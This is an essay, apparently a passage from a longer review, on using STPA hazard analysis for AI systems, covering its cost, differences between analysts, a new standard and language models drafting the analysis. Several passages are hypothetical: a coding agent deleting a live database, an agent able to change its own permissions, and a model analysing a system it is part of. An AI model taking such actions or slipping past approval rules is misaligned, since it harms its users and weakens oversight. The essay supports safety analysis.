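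Koessler and Schuett rate techniques for AI companies as "strongly recommended", "recommended" or "encouraged". They rate the bow tie diagram "recommended", partly because it is simple. STPA gets the lowest rating, "encouraged", although they value its comprehensive view of the system. The ratings suggest that a company should begin with a bow tie and keep STPA for problems too complex for a bow tie. Koessler and Schuett also advise companies to use several techniques together.

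For the sepsis ward, the central event of the bow tie might be "an infant with sepsis goes untreated for X hours". A doctor, a nurse and a developer could probably draw a useful version in an afternoon without special training. This would be a sensible start for a company that has no systematic method.

Google's figures support part of this advice. Its workshops confirm that STPA is hard to learn, which favours a method that people can use immediately. But an hour and a half was enough to find three flaws in the road closure software, so a first STPA session led by an experienced person need not take longer than a bow tie analysis.

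A company that keeps STPA for complex problems must also be able to recognise them. The road closure software looked simple to everyone who reviewed it. Under this rule, the team would probably have drawn a bow tie diagram and listed "software fails to add the closure" as a cause, with repeated attempts as the safeguard. They might never have asked what the software would have recorded about the closure once those attempts ran out. A better test may be how many teams or programs depend on each other's information, which people can judge before they start the analysis.

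### Narrowing the analysis

Mylius accepts that STPA can seem like a lot of work to companies under pressure to release products, and suggests concentrating on the losses that matter most. This would greatly reduce the work in the later steps. An analyst of the undersea compressor who cared only about dangerous gas leaks could have limited the follow-up to about one in seven of the unsafe control actions.

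Limiting an STPA to one loss would save much less time at the beginning than later, when analysts have fewer loss scenarios to write. As Mylius explains, they still need a detailed control structure and still have to ask whether each control action could lead to the chosen loss. A company would therefore still pay for most of the training, interviews and drawing.

Google narrows its analyses differently, by examining only part of the control structure. This takes less work but leaves whole areas unexamined. Snover says that analysts of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers have to deal with every problem, and that this doesn't work for commercial software. In this respect, a frontier AI company that worries about catastrophes is more like a nuclear plant than a commercial software company.

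This weakens Mylius's use of the Google pilot. The pilot shows that a partial STPA can find flaws worth fixing with little time and effort, but it doesn't show how much a search thorough enough for a safety case would take.

Mylius also argues that the effort should be proportional to the harm, and that defects cost far more to fix late in development. Both points are reasonable, but they support any good method of finding hazards early, such as FMEA, as much as they support STPA.

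### Measuring the cost in a pilot

Mylius's most useful proposal is that companies try STPA on one threat and record how many hours it takes. One or two people would learn the method, which Mylius thinks would take a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety. They would interview the staff who know the system, draw the control structure and write the scenarios. The company would compare the scenarios with the risks it had already identified, and weigh any new ones against the hours spent.

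Google's experience suggests that the pilot should also count the time of everyone the analysts interview and the time spent reviewing and fixing the problems they find. It also suggests including an experienced adviser, since a few weeks of study may not be enough for a beginner to draw a good diagram.

To compare STPA fairly with a bow tie or FMEA, the company could give another pair the same hours to use one of those methods, then ask someone to judge both lists of findings without knowing which pair wrote which.

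An AI company should continue its pilot until the next model arrives. The analysts could then record how many scenarios they had to rewrite and how long that took, which would give the company a much better idea of the yearly workload than the first analysis alone.

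## How much do the results depend on the analyst?

Two competent analysts who apply STPA to the same system will probably get noticeably different results. Safety researchers call this inter-analyst variability. The closest test of it used CAST, a related method for investigating accidents. Different analysts made the same choice only a little over half the time, even though the researchers had already drawn the control structure for them.

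### Five choices that shape the rest

Suppose a town council uses a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about help with rent. A software engineer and a former benefits caseworker each do an STPA of the chatbot independently, and both follow the four steps correctly.

| Choice | Engineer | Caseworker | What the engineer's results lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which losses count | The council's money and reputation | Also a tenant's home | Tenants who miss out on help they could have had |
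| Where the system ends | The chatbot and the website | Also the council's phone line | Misled tenants who phone and can't get through |
| Who is a controller | The council and the software supplier | Also the housing ombudsman, who can make the council reopen cases | Reasons why the ombudsman might act too late |
| What each controller believes | Tenants know that the chatbot only gives information | Tenants think its answer is the council's decision | Tenants who never apply because the chatbot said no |
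| When to stop asking why | "The chatbot gives an outdated answer" | Nobody tells the supplier when the rules change | A requirement to report rule changes to the supplier |

The choice of losses has the widest effect. When a tenant who qualifies for help doesn't apply, the council saves money, so the engineer's list counts this as a loss only if the newspapers report it. The engineer therefore writes no hazard for it, and so no unsafe control actions or loss scenarios.

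Leaving out the ombudsman works the same way, because a regulator who isn't in the diagram can't appear in a loss scenario. The invented hospital system had 18 scenarios per control action, and at that rate an ombudsman with three control actions would have added 54.

Nothing in the engineer's document would show that these scenarios are missing. A reader might ask about an empty cell in a table, but a controller that the engineer left out would have no cell. Every scenario in the document would still link back to a loss.

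A wrong belief or an analysis that stops too early is easier to correct, because a reviewer can read the entry and disagree with it. Anyone who has worked on the council's phone line could read "tenants know that the chatbot only gives information" and object.

The caseworker's analysis would have gaps too. For example, the engineer would be much more likely to know that the website might keep showing a stored copy of an old answer for a day after the supplier corrects it.

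Analysts often make these choices for practical reasons. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes an STPA of a radiotherapy system that adjusts treatment while it is under way. The analysts came from outside the department, which spared the clinicians a lot of work. They examined only the local department, leaving out the rest of the hospital, the vendors and the regulators. They highlighted the scenarios that most interested the department, given its recent experience and the gaps it saw in its safeguards. They acknowledge that this ranking is subjective and doesn't carry over to other departments, and that they may have overlooked some scenarios.

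### Tests of agreement

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other methods for analysing whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. It measured whether people got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how closely those results matched a reference analysis. People using STPA identified the most risks, but consistency and accuracy were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them.

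That study compared analyses by the same person. The best evidence on agreement between different people comes from *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), which covers CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet. AcciMap analysts place causes at different levels of a system, from equipment up to government, and draw links between them. AcciNet analysts attach causes to the tasks that people and machines perform.

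The researchers ran one-day workshops in Queensland, Australia, for people who worked in safety or human factors. For each method, participants had some training and a 30-minute group practice on a ferry disaster. They then spent an hour working alone on the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Thirty people did all this twice, four weeks apart. To compare participants with each other, the researchers used the second set of results from ten of the more experienced ones.

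For CAST, the researchers gave participants a list of 17 causes and a control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms. Participants matched each cause to a mechanism and then classified the kind of failure.

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. The researchers treat 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. When one analyst's choices are used to predict another's, a shared choice is a hit (H), a choice only the first made is a false alarm (FA), a choice only the second made is a miss (M), and an option both passed over is a correct rejection (CR):

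MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) ÷ √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

For example, suppose two analysts each match every one of the 17 causes to a single mechanism, and they agree on 10 causes. That gives 10 hits, 7 false alarms, 7 misses and 214 correct rejections. The hit rate is 10 out of 17, or 59%, and the coefficient is 0.56. The false alarm rate is only 3%, but a low rate is to be expected when both analysts reject most of the mechanisms for each cause.

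These were the actual results, with both parts of each task combined:

| Measure | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, four weeks apart (mean coefficient) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Different people (median coefficient) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Different people (median hit rate) | 57% | 42% | 42% |

People using CAST agreed with each other significantly more than people using the other methods (p < 0.001). But ten people make only 45 pairs, and the researchers counted each pair in both directions, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. Agreement was also well below the 80% hit rate the researchers consider acceptable. Only 14 of the 90 comparisons exceeded 80% when participants matched causes to mechanisms, and only 3 did when participants classified the failures.

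STPA teams working from scratch might agree even less, because participants in this study didn't have to choose the losses, draw the boundary or identify the controllers. Specialists might agree more than these participants did. Although the participants are called "expert analysts" in the paper's abstract, only two of the thirty rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training.

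The paper also summarises two smaller studies. In 2019, Goncalves Filho and colleagues compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The causes that different analysts identified overlapped by 65% when they used CAST and by 38% when they used AcciMap. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%, so the choice of method may have mattered more than the choice of analyst.

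In 2022, Igene and colleagues gave three teams the same healthcare case to analyse with AcciMap. They drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes. The teams agreed more about the people and physical processes directly involved than about causes higher up in the organisation. If the same is true of STPA, its results are least repeatable for management and regulatory causes, and finding those is one of the main reasons to use it.

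### Beginners against experts

Two analysts can agree because they made the same mistake, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared newly trained practitioners' results with expert analyses of the same accident. The match was weak to moderate for CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet, and below the researchers' target of 0.8.

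The experts' list may be incomplete. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert benchmark, but subject-matter experts judged that some of the "false alarms" might be credible risks. A low score can therefore mean that a beginner found something the expert had missed. The caseworker might do the same if the engineer's STPA were the benchmark.

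These studies come mostly from one circle of researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon and colleagues list the lack of evidence on reliability and validity among the field's long-standing problems.

### Are fault trees and FMEA any less dependent?

The Stuttgart experiment and the study of the car's collision avoidance system can't show how much the results depend on the analyst, because only one group or analyst used each method on each system.

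FMEA has one clear advantage over STPA for hardware such as a brake, because two analysts can work from an existing parts list and start with roughly the same rows, whereas two STPA analysts each draw their own diagram. Forgetting one valve also does less damage to an FMEA than forgetting a regulator does to an STPA. But a trained AI model has no parts list, and FMEA analysts also have to agree on their scores.

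Fault tree analysis also depends on an early choice by the analyst. If nobody picks "tenant loses home" as a top event, nobody draws a tree for it. HAZOP has the same weakness when analysts apply it to software diagrams, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. The results rest heavily on expert judgement, and the list of deviations may be wrong or incomplete if the diagrams are.

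Dependence on the analyst is a reason to distrust a single STPA, but not a good reason to prefer FMEA or a fault tree. Those older methods probably depend on judgement about as much, for AI systems in particular.

### When the controller is an AI model

An engineer can look up the temperature a thermostat has stored, and an analyst can ask a nurse what they thought was happening. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) recommends asking people who know the system why the controller would make a particular decision, as the simplest way to develop a scenario. On one real project, this took less than 15 minutes.

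No one can answer with the same authority about a large AI model, because its developers know how they trained it but can't reliably tell from its internal numbers how it represents its situation.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's live customer database. One analyst writes that the agent believed it was working on a test copy. Another writes that the agent knew the database was live but gave more weight to finishing its task. The first analyst would recommend labelling test systems more clearly, which wouldn't help if the second analyst is right. The agent's own explanation may help, but it may not describe what caused the deletion.

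The analysts may not need to settle this. A rule that the agent can't delete live data without a person's approval works in both cases, as long as the agent can't bypass it. When nobody can check a controller's process model, it makes sense to prefer requirements that don't depend on that model.

Agreement between analysts is weaker evidence of accuracy for AI than for brakes, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after release. If two analysts wrongly assume that an agent can't change its own permissions, both will leave out that control action, and comparing their analyses won't reveal the omission.

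Outsiders see only a company's written procedures, so two outside teams could agree simply because they read the same policy. They could still disagree, since *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly have drawn a different control structure.

### Mixed teams and outside review

Combining several people's work has the best experimental support, although the evidence is for Net-HARMS, not STPA. Dallat and Salmon found that accuracy improved significantly when they pooled individual results.

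If three analysts each independently find half of the real hazards, together they find 87.5% of them (1 − 0.5³). But if each also lists 20 hazards that aren't real, the combined list could contain 60 false ones. The researchers who tested CAST warn that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as correct findings.

The gain also depends on the analysts thinking differently from one another. Three software engineers would probably all leave out the ombudsman. An engineer, a caseworker and a tenant would do better, especially if each first listed the losses and controllers alone, because once they work from a shared diagram, they all miss what it leaves out.

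A company that can't spare a mixed team can ask domain experts to review the finished analysis. This takes less of the experts' time, but they will probably correct wrong entries more often than they notice missing ones, because reviewers tend to respond to what they are shown. One remedy is to ask them who can influence the system, and only then show them the diagram.

Thomas suggests a compromise in which a small trained team from several disciplines does most of the work, an STPA expert guides it, and other specialists answer questions when needed. This seems sensible, but no published trials have compared it with other arrangements.

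### A template for loss scenarios

In *Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems*, STPA's developers Thomas and Leveson (2012) criticized analysts' inconsistent use of the method as "ad hoc with no rigorous procedures". STPA later adopted a fixed sentence structure for unsafe control actions, but loss scenarios remained less structured.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, extends the fixed structure to scenarios. The analyst takes an unsafe control action and fills in a template for each of the four places in the control loop where trouble can lie. On the sepsis ward, one unsafe control action was that the clinician orders a blood test for an anaemic infant who shows no sign of infection. The templates turn it into these four starting points:

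| Place in the loop | Starting point | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The clinician's information correctly shows the infant's condition, but the clinician orders the test anyway | A protocol requires the test for every infant of this weight |
| Feedback path | The clinician's information doesn't show the infant's condition | The anaemia result is in another hospital's records |
| Control path | The clinician orders no test, but the staff receive an order for one | An order for another infant goes to the wrong record |
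| Controlled process | The staff receive no order, but the infant loses the blood anyway | A nurse takes extra blood in case the clinician wants the test later |

An analyst working without the templates might easily miss the last two rows, because the clinician does the right thing in both. The templates make the analyst consider these cases.

The analyst next looks for a broad solution to each starting point and adds detail only where necessary. To find detailed causes, they can ask specialists or work through a general model of a controller. The model prompts them to consider the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, interpretation of information, operating mode and other inputs.

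Thomas reports that the approach makes results more consistent and less dependent on the analyst, but takes longer to teach. The 2025 version lists 14 uses of the approach, from nuclear power to software at Google, all of which reportedly found important overlooked scenarios.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who look at a system a second time often find something new, whatever method they use. Many of the examples come from Thomas or others at MIT, and Thomas gives no figures for how often different analysts agreed. The templates guarantee agreement on the starting points only if the analysts begin with the same unsafe control action. They don't reveal a controller missing from the diagram, and analysts still have to think of the causes in the last column.

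### The SAE standard

STPA now has a standard, so critics can no longer say that it lacks one. SAE International's J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), defines the terms, the steps, the order of the work and what the analysts must deliver. SAE International says that organisations can use it to show that they have met a contract or regulation that calls for a safety assessment. Practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on it over five years, according to Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025).

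In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The engineers were talented and the project had run for several years, but its results disappointed the sponsor. The auditors scored the analysis on 70 items, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Two items didn't apply. Of the rest, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3, for a total of 12 points out of a possible 204.

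In the team's defence, the auditors note that J3307 appeared only in March 2025. They blame the poor results on the team having no experienced STPA facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviews and quality control. They contrast this with a US Air Force project that took about one to two weeks to follow their recommended steps before a flight test of aircraft flown by AI.

The audit shows that intelligent people can use STPA's vocabulary for years without doing most of the work it requires, but not that following the standard leads to better findings. Thomas helped develop STPA, Young is a consultant, and their recommendations include more training, facilitators and certification. They also say the audit explained a lack of progress that people might otherwise have blamed on STPA. They may be right in this case, but if supporters blamed every disappointing project on poor execution,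 no result could count against the method. J3307 makes a fairer test possible, because a project that scored well and still missed serious hazards would be evidence against STPA.

A standard can require analysts to list losses and draw a diagram, but it is much harder to write a rule for whose losses they should include. The engineer's analysis of the council chatbot could probably satisfy most of J3307 without listing the loss of a tenant's home.

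### Records that others can check

Software can check some of an analyst's work. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) points out that STPA has no automated protection against contradictions and invalid assumptions, and proposes using formal models to check whether safety constraints are consistent with the assumptions behind them. Such a check could reveal that one requirement assumes the phone line is open all night while another assumes it closes at five, but it wouldn't reveal that the analyst had left out an ombudsman, because an omission doesn't create a contradiction.

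*Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a Dalhousie University thesis, found that researchers rarely validate hazard analyses and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to do it. It proposes 15 tests of whether an STPA is comprehensive, accurate and credible. In interviews, STPA experts said they liked the step-by-step guidance, but the tests still need to be tried in practice.

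Regulators will also need people who can judge the STPAs that companies submit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used seminars and workshops to explore how its staff could learn to review STPAs independently, and found that participants could learn the concepts.

Reviewers can check an analysis more thoroughly if analysts also record what they left out. For example, a caseworker could dispute the claim "We considered the housing ombudsman and left it out because it rarely handles benefit cases." Analysts can't record a party they never thought of, but a short list of rejected losses and controllers lets a reviewer see how widely they looked.

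## Can language models do part of the analysis?

Language models can draft much of the third and fourth steps of an STPA, where analysts do most of the writing. They are less useful in the first two steps, which depend on facts about an organisation that may not be written down. In one 2025 experiment, reviewers judged most of a model's entries correct, but researchers have rarely measured how many hazards models miss.

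### Which steps suit a model

The table of unsafe control actions is the easiest part to automate, because an ordinary program can create the empty cells. The invented hospital system has 20 control actions, so its table has 80 cells, four for each action. A language model can then propose an entry for each cell or explain why it should stay empty. Models can also suggest loss scenarios, group similar ones, and check that each links back to a hazard and a loss.

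A model may also supply facts that the analyst doesn't know. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, expect models to help with widely documented risks that a particular analyst overlooks. They think risks peculiar to one system still need a human specialist. On the sepsis ward, a model would probably mention that antibiotics can spoil a blood sample, because medical textbooks cover this. The unlinked monitor is particular to that ward, so somebody has to learn about it by watching the staff or asking them.

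The control structure raises the same problem, since a model given only the hospital's protocol will draw the hospital as the protocol describes it. So the staff interviews that Mylius recommends would still be necessary.

Choosing the losses is partly a moral decision. A model could easily suggest that a tenant might lose their home because of a council's chatbot, a loss that the engineer in the earlier example left out. But the council still has to decide whether it is responsible for that loss.

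### The first experiments

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested ChatGPT on three versions of a water heater, the most complex of which had extra valves and a heat exchanger. They asked 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether turning on the heater too early could make the water leave the tank at over 90°C. Then they both marked every word of the answers.

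Diemert and Weber judged 35% of the words in ChatGPT's answers correct and useful, 38% correct but useless, and 27% wrong. The share of wrong words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. According to one answer, the inflow valve doesn't affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although cold water flowing in cools it. They add that checking ChatGPT's reasoning often gave them ideas that weren't in the answer, a benefit their scores don't measure.

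Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's results with published human analyses of a car's emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand. When they made a single general request, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions in the human analyses but found new ones. When they took it through STPA step by step, it found all those in the human analyses and more. The results were best when experts corrected the output between steps, but this took the most time and skill, and the results then depended partly on the experts' own knowledge.

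A prompt built around STPA's definition of an unsafe control action also raised the share of correct entries by 6 percentage points compared with a general-purpose prompt, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action. Adjusting prompts to reduce errors may therefore increase omissions. Unlike Diemert and Weber, Qi and colleagues found no significant decline in quality as the diagrams became more complex, but their samples were small.

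### Newer models

These results are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues found about half of ChatGPT's output correct. That study gave the model one control action at a time, whereas Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of the whole control structure, along with losses and hazards that people had written.

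The researchers asked a language model for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for the airliner wheel brakes in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios useful and none wrong.

The score for the scenarios is hard to believe. The prompt included hazards that the handbook uses for other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting data. The researchers define an incorrect scenario as one that doesn't pertain to the system, so this one should have counted as wrong. Without the 22, only 27 scenarios were useful. In addition, the five scenarios printed in the paper are single failures, such as a structural failure of the wing, and analysts hardly need STPA to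 think of them.

GPT-4o did better at checking links. The researchers gave it 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook and asked which belonged together. It identified every link in the handbook and proposed nine more. Some of these appear to be oversights in the handbook, such as the link between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring a bystander. This seems a good use for a model, because a person can judge a proposed link in seconds. However, the handbook is public, so the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

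*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a program creates the cells of the analysis table and a language model fills them, so the model can't skip one. But the model also draws the control structure, and any controller it leaves out gets no cells. When one model returned eight incomplete answers, the program logged the problem but marked those cells "not applicable". Anyone who read only the table could mistake this for a judgement that the action was safe.

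One study tested five models on a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. No human experts reviewed the lists, so it isn't clear whether the longer ones contained more real hazards or more padding. All five models are well behind the best ones available now.

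The results also depended on how the team described the system. In another test, one short description left out the component that compares different models' answers, and the resulting analysis didn't include the main hazard connected with it. The team also wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing safety standards that don't exist. Adding 21 specific rules for STPA to the instructions raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

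The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Wrong items | Items missed from a human list | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | 27% of words | Not measured | Counted with other useless text |
| Qi and colleagues | Varied with the prompt | Some after a single request, none when guided step by step | No rate given |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | 10% of unsafe control actions, 0% of scenarios | Not measured | No rate given |
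| Tetteh and colleagues | Not measured | No human list | No rate given |

Duplicates are hard to count because models describe the same hazard in different words. Tetteh and colleagues' tool matches items from different lists by the words they share. When the team compared meanings instead, the share of matching items was 43 to 61 percentage points higher for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. The lack of data on missed items is a more serious problem than the difficulty of counting duplicates, because reviewers can delete duplicates and wrong entries but may not notice that an item is missing.

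### Drafting and sorting scenarios for a frontier company

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios for the 22 unsafe control actions in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, their analysis of a company with an AI coding agent. The scenarios were too detailed for such a simple control structure, so the team used a separate instance of the same model to group them. The final table lists 35 general causes.

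The team warns that a model's help can skew which scenarios people consider, and that readers should treat the results as candidates, not a complete list. This may be why the table omits the scenario in which a safety team stops the agent too late because it fears the consequences. The model may never have proposed that scenario, or it may have been lost when the scenarios were grouped. Readers can't tell which from the final table, so analysts who use a model this way should also publish the ungrouped list.

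Using the same model to generate and sort scenarios adds another risk. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when one language model reviews another's code, the two may have similar blind spots. A model that sorts its own scenarios is even less likely to correct for its blind spots.

### Does automation save work?

Writing the 360 loss scenarios for the invented hospital system took 120 hours. If a model drafted them and an engineer spent ten minutes checking each against what happens on the ward, the work would take 60 hours. But a model can just as easily produce 1,000 scenarios, and checking those would take 167 hours, longer than it took to write the original 360.

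The choice of model could have a similar effect. At five minutes per entry, checking a list of average length from Tetteh and colleagues' test would take less than four hours if GPT-4o wrote it and more than fifteen if Claude Sonnet 4 did.

NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman doubt that language models would save much. Their 2025 paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works on using the models for the structured arguments in safety cases. Eight of the works tested the idea in some way. Some researchers asked a model about notation that online manuals explain. Others checked whether it could reproduce published examples, which may have been in its training data and were much smaller than real safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman concluded that the tools remain "experimental" and that nobody had shown them to be effective.

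The test on the handbook's brakes has the weakness that Graydon and Lehman describe, though their review isn't about STPA. Their argument about cost also applies to STPA. They think the hard part of safety work is the thinking, so a company that automates the writing may save little more than typing. Supervising a model is also a different job from analysing a system, and researchers don't know how well engineers supervise one. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with cheaper aids, such as checklists. Barrett and colleagues' table of causes of loss of control would be a good checklist to try.

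Mylius is more hopeful. STPA divides the work into small, well-defined tasks and records how each result follows from earlier ones, which makes a model's contribution easier to check than an answer to an open-ended question. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods share this advantage. In reply to Graydon and Lehman, Mylius argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could soon be much more reliable. Another reason to use language models is that AI may otherwise advance faster than human safety teams can analyse it.

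Mylius is probably right that models will make fewer mistakes, but this doesn't fully answer Graydon and Lehman. Better models may even make supervision harder, because a reviewer who finds one wrong entry in 500 will probably read less carefully than one who finds five in 50. Staff also learn from doing the analysis. The Google team that noticed missing feedback while drawing its diagram might have overlooked it if a model had drawn the diagram.

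### Replacing the analyst's blind spots

A model is more consistent than a group of people in at least the number of unsafe control actions it identifies. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated their tests with four of the models, that number usually varied by 12% or less. Runs with similar totals may still list different actions, however, and switching to another company's model could change the total fourfold. The results therefore depend on both the choice of model and the person who describes the system to it.

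A popular model could also lead to the same omissions in many analyses. If ten hospitals each hire a different analyst, one analyst may think of the unlinked monitor, but if all ten hospitals use the same model with similar descriptions, they may all miss it.

As in a team of human analysts, it seems safest for people to write their own list before they look at the model's. They can then add anything they missed that the model found. This gives up much of the time saved, but the model can't influence the first list, and comparing the two lists gives the company some idea of what people and the model each tend to miss.

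Frontier AI companies have a particular reason for caution, because they might use a model to write the STPA of a coding agent built on that same model. The model would then influence the analysis of a system it is part of, which Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard.

Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool and found related problems. For example, somebody could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could fail to record which model had produced a result. The tool now logs a digital fingerprint of every prompt and answer. It also blocks the PDF report while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason for releasing it. An auditor could use these records to check which model and description the company had used, but not to find out whether the model had left out a scenario about itself.
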